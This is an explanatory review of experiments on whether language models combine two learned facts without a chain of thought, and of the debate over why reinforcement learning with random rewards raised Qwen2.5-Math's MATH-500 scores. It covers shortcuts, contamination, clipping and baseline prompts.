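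A model may have learned both facts behind a two-step question and still answer it without combining them. For example, it may link *Imagine* directly to Yoko Ono, without using the fact that John Lennon sang it, because the song and Ono so often appear together in its training data. Researchers have tried to prevent this by filtering real facts, inventing both facts, or inventing only one. Their results range from complete failure to about 80% success, and much of that variation comes from the choice of facts.

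### Filtering real facts

A test set from 2024 uses only real facts but excludes any question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of the 4.8 billion documents searched. This removes questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, a question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, so the answer is the United States. But many documents mention both Johansson and the United States, so a model could answer correctly without using her birth year.

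They also dropped questions that a model could answer from only part of the wording. If a question leaves out Johansson and asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics, "the United States" is still a good guess, because it has hosted them more often than any other country.

By these standards, 85% of an earlier test set was prone to shortcuts. On the filtered set, the best models joined the facts in about 80% of questions whose bridge was a country, but in about 5% of those whose bridge was a year. A single average over the whole set would have hidden this difference, which may arise because training data contains a great deal about each country as a subject, while a year mostly appears as a detail about something else.

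The document search is an imperfect check because the developers of the best models don't publish their pretraining text. The 4.8 billion documents searched are a substitute, and two names that never appear together in them may still appear together in the actual pretraining text. If something never occurs in $n$ independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). Here that is one document in 1.6 billion, so a collection of similar documents four times as large as the one searched could include about a dozen that contain both names. This limit applies only if the unpublished text resembles the documents searched, which it may not if it includes licensed books or AI-written text. A search for names can also miss nicknames and translations.

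The filter can also remove pairs that offer no shortcut, since two names may appear in the same long list without giving a model any reason to connect them. Dropping these pairs tends to leave more obscure subjects, which could make the remaining questions harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

### Two invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024, revised 2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the search by inventing both facts. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then ask the model which city Russ's spouse was born in. No pretraining document can connect Russ to Showing, and neither name is a clue to the other.

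The researchers generated 693 such pairs of facts and split them into two groups:

| Pairs of facts | Single facts | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| 450 practice pairs | In training | In training, with and without a chain of thought |
| 243 test pairs | In training | Only in the test |

Each question and answer appears in 30 wordings, which makes 68,580 training examples. The practice pairs teach the model the form of a two-step question and reward it for learning a general way to answer one. If the model fails on the other 243 pairs, an unfamiliar question form can't be the reason.

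After this training, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the two-step questions when they could write out their reasoning. Without it, all four scored no better than chance. (A reply from an open model that named the spouse on the way to the city counted as wrong, since this would have been a short chain of thought.)

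One possible cause was the order in which the model stores the facts. A model can only use Hay to look up Showing if it finds Hay in an earlier layer than the one that stores Showing. If storage were random, about half the pairs would be in the right order and the model should get about half the questions right, so a score at chance suggests another cause. To check, the researchers trained the first fact of each pair into Llama's early layers and the second into later ones, but Llama still failed the two-step questions.

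### Comparing the loss with shuffled answers

Accuracy can miss partial learning, so for the two open models Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the right answers. They compared it with the loss on the same answers in shuffled order:

$$L_{\text{right}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(a_i \mid q_i), \qquad L_{\text{shuffled}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(a_{\pi(i)} \mid q_i)$$

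Here $a_i$ is the right answer to question $q_i$, and $\pi$ is a random reordering that gives each question an answer from the test set.

Suppose a model has learned only that the answer is one of 243 cities and spreads its probability evenly over them. Both losses are then $\ln 243 \approx 5.5$. If the model instead gives the right city a probability of 2% and divides the rest evenly among the others, the loss on the right answers falls to 3.9, while the shuffled loss stays at about 5.5. The gap of 1.6 means that the right city is about five times as probable as any other city, although the model might still never output it.

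This baseline serves much the same purpose as the shuffled-question baseline. If the model prefers certain cities regardless of the question, the preference affects both losses equally. In the experiment the two losses were nearly identical throughout training, which is much stronger evidence of failure than a score of zero because it shows that the models had not even begun to favor the right answers.

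However, shuffling doesn't control for hints in the question. If a person's name suggested the right country, it would lower the loss on the right answers but not the shuffled loss, just as real learning would. The names Russ and Showing avoid this problem, but names in the researchers' later experiment may not.

### Both facts in one document

Llama 3 8B could answer some of the two-step questions without a chain of thought once the researchers put both facts of a pair in the same training document, always with the marriage first.

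Success when both facts share a document doesn't show that the model joined them, because the shared document restores a shortcut. When the model learns to predict "Showing" in such a document, "Russ" is already in the preceding text. Training can therefore strengthen a direct link from Russ to Showing, which the model can later use without retrieving Hay. When the facts are in separate documents, the model is never trained to predict "Showing" from text that contains "Russ". Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation.

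A simple test would be to reverse the order of the facts, so that every document gives Hay's birthplace before mentioning Russ. The model would then never practise predicting "Showing" after "Russ", and *The Reversal Curse* suggests that a link learned in the other direction would not help. If the score then fell to chance, the direct link probably caused the earlier success.

The researchers tested how close together the facts need to be. Extra sentences about the couple's heights and love of climbing made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten reduced it to chance. Even then, the loss stayed below the shuffled loss. The researchers interpret this as a sign of some two-step reasoning, but a weak direct link would have the same effect. The result also supports the decision to search whole documents when filtering real facts, since a shortcut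 can apparently form across a lot of intervening text.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found no such benefit from putting facts side by side. They trained Llama 2 13B on the birth years of invented people and on which people were born in the same year. On questions about birth years that the model could work out only by combining these facts, it scored 5.0% with the facts apart and 6.0% with them together. Guessing among the 20 possible years would score 5%.

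But this model may never have learned the second fact in a usable form. It learned who shared a birth year by answering yes-or-no questions about two named people, and a model can do this without being able to name one person when given the other. When the researchers later trained it to name the matching person before answering, it named the right one 0% of the time. The low score is therefore weak evidence of whether the model can combine facts that it can recall.

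Another of their tasks gives better evidence of a failure to combine facts. The model had learned two people's birth years and had to determine whether they were the same. It was right 50.8% of the time when it answered directly, where guessing would give 50%, and 93.5% of the time after it was trained to state both years first.

### One invented fact and one real fact

Balesni and colleagues then replaced one of the invented facts with a real one. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked when her favorite language was released or who created it. The model had to learn Nadia's preference from fine-tuning but already knew about Scala from pretraining.

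They made 17 datasets of about 20 invented facts each, covering different kinds of real things, and fine-tuned a separate model on each, with three runs per dataset. The models recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and answered about 65% of questions about the real ones. If joining never failed, they should therefore have answered about

$$0.99 \times 0.65 \approx 64\%$$

of the two-step questions. They answered about 20%, or just under a third of that.

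Some of the 20% could be luck. The models could output only answers from the test set, which prevents refusals and irrelevant replies but makes guessing easier. With 20 equally likely answers, a model that failed to join the facts would still be right 5% of the time. Allowing for this, the models joined the facts in about 16% of all questions, or a quarter of the possible 64%. Guessing would help more if several people shared an answer. But luck can't explain the whole result, because the loss also fell well below the shuffled loss.

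The same model failed completely when both facts were invented but had some success when only one was. The researchers call this surprising and leave the explanation to future work. Their early trials ruled out differences in learning rate, passes through the data and rewording as the cause, but not the difference in the number of facts. The first experiment taught each model 693 pairs, while the second taught it about 20 facts. Teaching a model only 20 pairs in which both facts are invented would make the comparison fairer.

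### Do the names give the answers away?

In another of the paper's examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland. Virtanen is one of the most common surnames there, so a model that had never seen her name could guess the country from it and correctly answer "Helsinki" when asked for the capital of the country where she was born. It would still have to recall that Helsinki is the capital of Finland, but it would not have used anything it learned from fine-tuning.

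The Scala example doesn't have this problem, since a Finnish surname doesn't suggest that programming language. Many of the invented people also seem to have double surnames from different parts of the world, which makes the hints less reliable because "Hassan" is as much evidence against Finland as "Virtanen" is for it.

The paper reports no test of the untrained model on these questions, but its design limits how much the names could matter. If the names gave away every answer in the country dataset and none in the others, that dataset would score 100%, and the other 16 would still have to average 15% to bring the overall average to 20%. Hints about countries therefore can't explain most of the success, but the researchers' statement that shortcuts could not produce an above-chance score is too strong for the country questions.

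Testing the untrained model on the same questions would settle this with little effort. So would training two models on data that differ only in whether Nadia comes from Finland or Peru.

### Spurious successes and spurious failures

Balesni and colleagues conclude from these contradictory results that filtering and invented facts reduce spurious successes, but that invented facts may cause spurious failures, because a model learns them in a very different way from the facts it picks up in pretraining. A spurious success is a right answer that comes from memorisation or a shortcut, such as connecting Yoko Ono directly to *Imagine*. A spurious failure is a low score caused by an artificial experiment rather than by a real limit on what models can do.

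The change in the paper's title illustrates the risk. The 2024 title began with *The Two-Hop Curse* and went on to state that models trained on two linked facts fail to learn the fact that follows from them. The title of the 2025 revision mentions only "lessons".

There is now good evidence that some of the failure was spurious. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, repeated the mixed experiment with an extended version of the same datasets, containing 1,380 two-step questions. Shi compared ordinary fine-tuning with methods that also train the model's internal state at the words that refer to the bridge:

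| Training method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11% | 17% |
| Also match the stored embedding of the bridge's name | 11% | 17% |
| Also make the internal state predict the bridge's name | 20% | 22% |
| Also match the internal state after reading the bridge's name | 41% | 49% |
| No joining needed, because the question names the bridge | 66% | 67% |

The second and third rows show methods that Balesni and colleagues had tried without success on invented pairs. The fourth row shows Shi's method, which trains the phrase "Nadia's favorite programming language" to produce nearly the same internal state as the original model has when it reads "Scala" in a neutral sentence. With this method, Llama answered almost three quarters of the questions it could answer when the bridge was named, compared with a quarter after ordinary fine-tuning.

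Shi's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to output "Scala" but not to treat Nadia's favorite language as Scala in an intermediate step of reasoning. Balesni and colleagues had suspected something similar. In a separate experiment, Shi fine-tuned models to change a fact about a real person, such as their citizenship, then asked about something that depended on it, such as the head of state of that person's country. After fine-tuning with existing methods, Qwen answered 21–28% of the fill-in-the-blank questions correctly. When Shi replaced its internal state at the bridge with the one produced by reading the new country's name, it answered 54–55% correctly. The model could evidently take the second step once it had the bridge in the right form.

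Shi's training arguably does part of the joining for the model, since it makes a description of the bridge look like the bridge itself. But Shi reports that in the experiment with changed facts, the method worked equally well on the 75% of questions whose description of the bridge had not appeared in training. So the model had not just memorised a substitute for particular phrases. The higher scores still don't show that models would learn to join facts this well from ordinary text.

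That experiment also gives a baseline from the same questions, since Qwen joined 54% of the chains when the facts were the original, real ones. It joined 30% after ordinary fine-tuning on a changed fact, and 71% with Shi's method. Shortcuts could have raised the 54%, because the real subject and answer may appear together in pretraining text. They could not have helped in the same way with the changed facts, so the 54% may overstate Qwen's ability to join facts and the 30% may understate it.

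### Facts in the prompt

Another way to avoid differences between pretraining and fine-tuning is to put both facts in the prompt. The model then doesn't need to recall anything, so the test measures only whether it can combine the facts it reads. A later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* series (Allen-Zhu, December 2025) reports such a test on models trained from scratch.

Each prompt gives three people's birth years, then introduces three others and states whose birth year each of them shares. The model has to complete a sentence giving the birth year of one of these other people. Every model retrieved directly stated years with at least 99% accuracy. But on the two-step version, nearly all scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. The only exceptions were Transformers (the standard design for language models) with 8 billion parameters,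 trained on a trillion tokens, which reached about 50%. Their advantage mostly disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

A score of 50% is hard to interpret. If a model joins the facts in a fraction $f$ of cases and guesses in the rest, then

$$f + \frac{1-f}{3} = 0.5, \qquad f = 0.25$$

But a model that never combined the facts would also score 50% if it ruled out one wrong year and guessed between the other two.

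Hu and colleagues also put the facts in the prompt, and Llama 2 13B scored 100% on their birth-year question. The wrong years in Allen-Zhu's prompts probably explain much of the difference between the two results. Hu and colleagues supplied only the facts that the question required, so their simplest birth-year prompt presumably contained one year, which the model could copy. Allen-Zhu's prompts contained three, so copying a year at random would usually fail. Balesni and colleagues used an even stricter version, which mixed the relevant pair with facts about ten other couples in random order, and Llama 3 8B still scored above zero.

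The models also had different training. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues and Balesni and colleagues used models already trained as chatbots. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may learn the skill, so the result is not evidence of a permanent limit.

### Newer models on real facts

Much larger models can join real facts even when no document is likely to contain both the subject and the answer. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests this with questions that combine well-known but unrelated facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium's atomic number is 37, so the bridge is 1937.

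This reduces the need to search for shared documents, but Greenblatt also had to prevent lucky guesses. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided familiar phrases such as "the 17th US president", because a model may treat that as another name for Andrew Johnson, which would reduce the two steps to one.

| Model and prompt | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
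|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, question only | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, question only | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler is a count from 1 to 300 after the question. It contains no reasoning, but it gives the model more tokens to process before it answers. GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

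These scores predate the current generation of models, which may do better. Judging by these scores, the 5% found earlier for questions passing through a year already seems out of date, although the two sets of questions are too different to compare directly. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

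Even with these controls, the choice of real facts affects the result. When Greenblatt kept only facts that seemed better known, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two-step questions and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, which narrowed the gap between them from 29 points to 1. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is much better at recalling obscure award winners. If so, part of its original lead came from knowing more facts rather than from combining them better.

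## Reinforcement learning with random rewards

The experiments so far trained models on text that stated or implied something new. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A higher score afterwards still raises the question of whether the model learned something new or already had the ability. In 2025, comparison runs with random rewards changed how researchers interpreted some very large score gains.

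### Training on automatically checked answers

Mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can compare a final answer with the known one. In the experiments below, the model typically writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

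$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right one gets $A = 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $A = -0.58$. Training raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with a positive $A$ and lowers it in those with a negative $A$. If all 16 rewards are the same, the weights don't change.

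Reinforcement learning doesn't show the model worked solutions. It can only make the model more likely to write things it already writes at least occasionally, so pretraining knowledge is especially hard to separate from what the model learns from it.

### The gain that random rewards reproduced

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics. They tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, where it began at 49.4%. They used several reward rules and kept the other training settings the same, so the runs were close to matched training arms:

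| Reward | Which solutions earn it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those with the answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| Deliberately wrong | Those with a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Each one with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain seen with correct rewards, so only the remaining 7.7 points seem to depend on the rewards being correct. Without the other runs, the whole gain would look like the result of learning from correct feedback.

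Training with no rewards changed nothing, as expected. With other reward probabilities, from 0.1% to 70%, the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points.

With random or wrong rewards, scores for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or fell, even though correct rewards helped several of them. Many researchers had tested new training methods mainly on Qwen models. When Shao and colleagues tried two of those methods on other model families, the gains often disappeared.

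They also disappeared on newer questions. On the 2024 edition of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On the 2025 edition, written after the models' release, rewards other than the correct one changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. (Each edition has only 30 questions, so differences of a couple of points mean little.)

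### Why random rewards can't teach the answers

A random reward has the same probability whether a solution is right or wrong:

$$P(r_i = 1 \mid \text{right}) = P(r_i = 1 \mid \text{wrong}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The rewards therefore contain no information about which answers are right. Because $A$ averages zero, training pushes right solutions down as often as it pushes them up, even if most of the rewarded solutions are right. Apart from luck, the improvement must come from what the model had already learned, from the text of the prompts, or from the training algorithm.

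Deliberately wrong rewards are a less clean control than random ones. Shao and colleagues used the model's own most common answers as labels and kept only the problems where these were wrong. Many of the labels may have been close to correct, so training could have rewarded reasoning that was mostly sound. The model also had to give an answer that the grading program could read, so training rewarded good formatting.

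Training on wrong labels doesn't always help. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that a model's accuracy fell when it was trained entirely on wrong labels. Its average reward was still 149% higher than during training on correct labels, because the wrong labels matched mistakes it already favored. A high reward during training is therefore not evidence of learning.

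### Completing problems from their opening words

The gain may come from the model having seen the test questions and their answers during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this by showing models only the beginning of each problem. For example, when given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the related model Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly, which asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

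The table shows how often each model completed a problem word for word:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first 80% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first 60% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, first 80% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, first 60% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 17.8% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 5.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
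| MinervaMath | 2.9% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

When shown only 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is hard to explain unless the test problems were in Qwen's training data.

The test needs its own baseline because some endings are easy to guess. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 problems from their first 80%, although they were written after the model's release. Showing less of each problem prevents most such guesses. A low score is also weaker evidence that a model wasn't trained on a problem than a high score is that it was, since the model may have been trained on a paraphrase, or on too few copies to reproduce the text.

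Even a high score doesn't prove that recalled answers caused the improvement, because a model that remembered the answers could presumably have given many of them before the reinforcement learning.

### Newly generated arithmetic

To remove prior exposure, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers from 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, once with 5-step problems and once with 10-step problems.

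Correct rewards improved the model steadily, and it passed the untrained model's best result from 16 attempts at each problem. Random and deliberately wrong rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, and these mostly disappeared at 10 steps. Performance collapsed when the researchers inverted the reward so that only wrong answers earned it. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from prior exposure to the test. If they had come from Qwen's general strength in mathematics, random rewards should have helped with new problems too.

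The new problems, however, differ from MATH-500 in more than being new. They test long calculations, with answers such as 6490.42220471333, while many MATH-500 problems require choosing a method. The correct reward also differed from the usual one. The model would almost never have matched such answers exactly, so the researchers gave partial credit for close ones:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|, 1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon}, 1\right)$$

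Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct answer and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The random reward was still 0 or 1. New problems in the style of MATH-500, with the usual 0-or-1 reward, would make a closer comparison.

### Recalled habits instead of recalled answers

Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards bring out a way of solving problems that the model learned in pretraining. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions to MATH-500 contained Python code, though the model had no way to run it and made up the output. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. After training with random rewards, as many as 95.6% of solutions contained code.

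More frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain if its accuracy stayed the same:

$$0.956 \times 60.9\% + 0.044 \times 28.0\% \approx 59.5\%$$

This is about 10 points above the starting score, or roughly half of the 21.4-point gain. The rest would have to come from more accurate solutions.

Direct tests also suggest that code explains only part of the improvement. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training, but the same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. This helps explain why strengthening a model's habits doesn't help every model. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from any solution containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the deliberately wrong reward still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. Other habits, such as not repeating the same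 text, may have contributed.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed. This suggests that it used solution habits rather than recalled answers, since a memorised answer would be wrong for the new numbers. Solution habits are also pretraining knowledge, but unlike recalled answers they can help with new problems, so which explanation is right affects how useful the trained model is.

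### How an algorithm can turn noise into a push

Neither explanation shows why random rewards would strengthen anything. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far a token's probability can move in each round of training. In their setup, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. Above the upper limit, positive values of $A$ have no effect, but negative values still lower the probability. Below the lower limit, only positive values have an effect, and they raise the probability.

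If a token starts with a probability of 2%, its upper limit is 2.4%, so random rewards can raise it only slightly before the limit restricts further increases. For a token that starts at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach, so its increases are never restricted. It can still fall to its lower limit of 68%, where the rule favors raising it again. On average, random rewards therefore make the model's most likely tokens even more likely.

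Wu and colleagues accept the clipping mechanism but think it strengthens memorised answers on MATH-500. Clipping and prior exposure are therefore compatible explanations, since clipping would explain why training on random rewards changes the model, and prior exposure would explain which answers that change strengthens.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a much simpler problem with two equally good choices. GRPO moved toward whichever choice the model already favored, while REINFORCE, an older, simpler algorithm, behaved as expected. It is less clear whether the drift matters much in a language model. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards gave no meaningful improvement on average, but some runs still reached high accuracy.

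Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) calculated a limit on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, which isn't enough to make them better. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, another Qwen-based family. They attribute these gains to the models' initial strength, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer for random rewards to reinforce.

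For use as a control, the random-reward run doesn't require a settled explanation, because any general push from the algorithm affects both matched arms.

### Starting scores that were too low

All the gains on MATH-500 depend on the starting score of 49.4%, which Shao and colleagues measured with the model's default prompt. They also tried other prompts on the same untrained model:

| Prompt | Right answers | Answers the program could read |
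|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default instructions | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Prompt from a 2025 evaluation study | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Prompt from another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| A paragraph of meaningless Latin filler text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The filler text raised the score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards. The program could read 5.2 percentage points more answers than with the default prompt, so easier-to-read answers can explain at most 5.2 of the 19.4 points.

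Wu and colleagues found a similar effect from the chat template, the markers that show where a user's message and the model's reply begin. The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. The template made little difference to the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, which scored 82.2% with it and 83.6% without. The base model had not been trained with the template, so any training that uses it may improve the score by teaching the model that format.

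Measured against 72.2%, the results look very different:

| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 72.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5% | 29.1 | 6.3 |
| Deliberately wrong | 73.5% | 24.1 | 1.3 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | −1.4 |

These differences are approximate, because the starting score of 72.2% comes from another research group, and with 500 questions each score has a standard error of about 2 points. But the gain from random rewards disappears. Correct rewards still gain 6.3 points, which is close to the 7.7 points by which they beat random rewards, so two quite different controls give similar estimates of what the correct feedback added.

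The problem affected other work too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported starting scores well below those in Qwen's own releases or in standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when measured properly. Besides the prompt and the answer format, they point to the sampling settings and the maximum reply length.

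A poor prompt can therefore make the untrained model's baseline too low, as refusals did in the city test. A researcher can try several reasonable prompts, with and without the template, and choose the best one for each model. The prompts should be compared on a separate set of questions, so that a lucky score on the test doesn't decide the choice. The trained model should get the same choice of prompts, or the comparison will favor the untrained model.

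A fair prompt corrects the measured gain but doesn't rule out prior exposure, because the model's 72.2% score before reinforcement learning may include many remembered answers.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recalled answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As training with wrong rewards progressed, the model assigned higher probability to the right answers on MATH-500 but lower probability to the problems and answers as a whole. In Llama and OLMo 2, both probabilities fell. They traced the effect to a few middle layers. By strengthening or weakening certain units there, they could raise or lower scores on the tests they considered contaminated.

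This is the most direct evidence for recall, but the researchers treated every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. That would include questions it got right because of better formatting or more use of code. Scores also changed a lot on MinervaMath, one of their two main test sets, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B had completed only 0.4% of its problems when given the first 60% of each. Either the completion test misses some kinds of exposure or part of the change has another cause. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, the gain was small and came from the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues think this gain may reflect formatting and existing abilities.

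Prior exposure is harder to defend as a general explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that random or wrong rewards can help Llama too, though only on two kinds of logic task. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on synthetic arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised.

Mao and colleagues compared two OLMo 2 checkpoints, one from the end of the main pretraining and one from soon after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more task-focused text. They had each checkpoint write a set of solutions, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on both sets:

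| Checkpoint that wrote the solutions | Checkpoint trained on them | Starting score | Average gain in points | Best final score of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each set, both checkpoints trained on the same solutions with the same rewards. The difference between them therefore can't be due to how many wrong solutions were rewarded, which is Chen and colleagues' explanation. Something already in the later checkpoint must have made it respond more strongly.

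In another experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, a slightly later checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Training on meaningless questions can't teach arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do much of it. A better prompt might have revealed some of that ability without training.

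The highest scores should be interpreted cautiously because they come from the best of 16 or 32 runs. Random rewards change the model differently in each run, and choosing the run with the best test score reintroduces information about which answers are right. The average gains are better evidence, and they are much smaller in the comparison of checkpoints.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), an October review, considers the dispute still open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, the low starting score seems enough to explain the size of the random-reward gain. The model's prior exposure to the test is well established, but the share of its accuracy that comes from remembered answers is less certain. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random or wrong rewards as a routine control. Individual runs vary so much that a reliable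 comparison needs several, and each run in the original experiments took about 24 hours on eight A100 chips.
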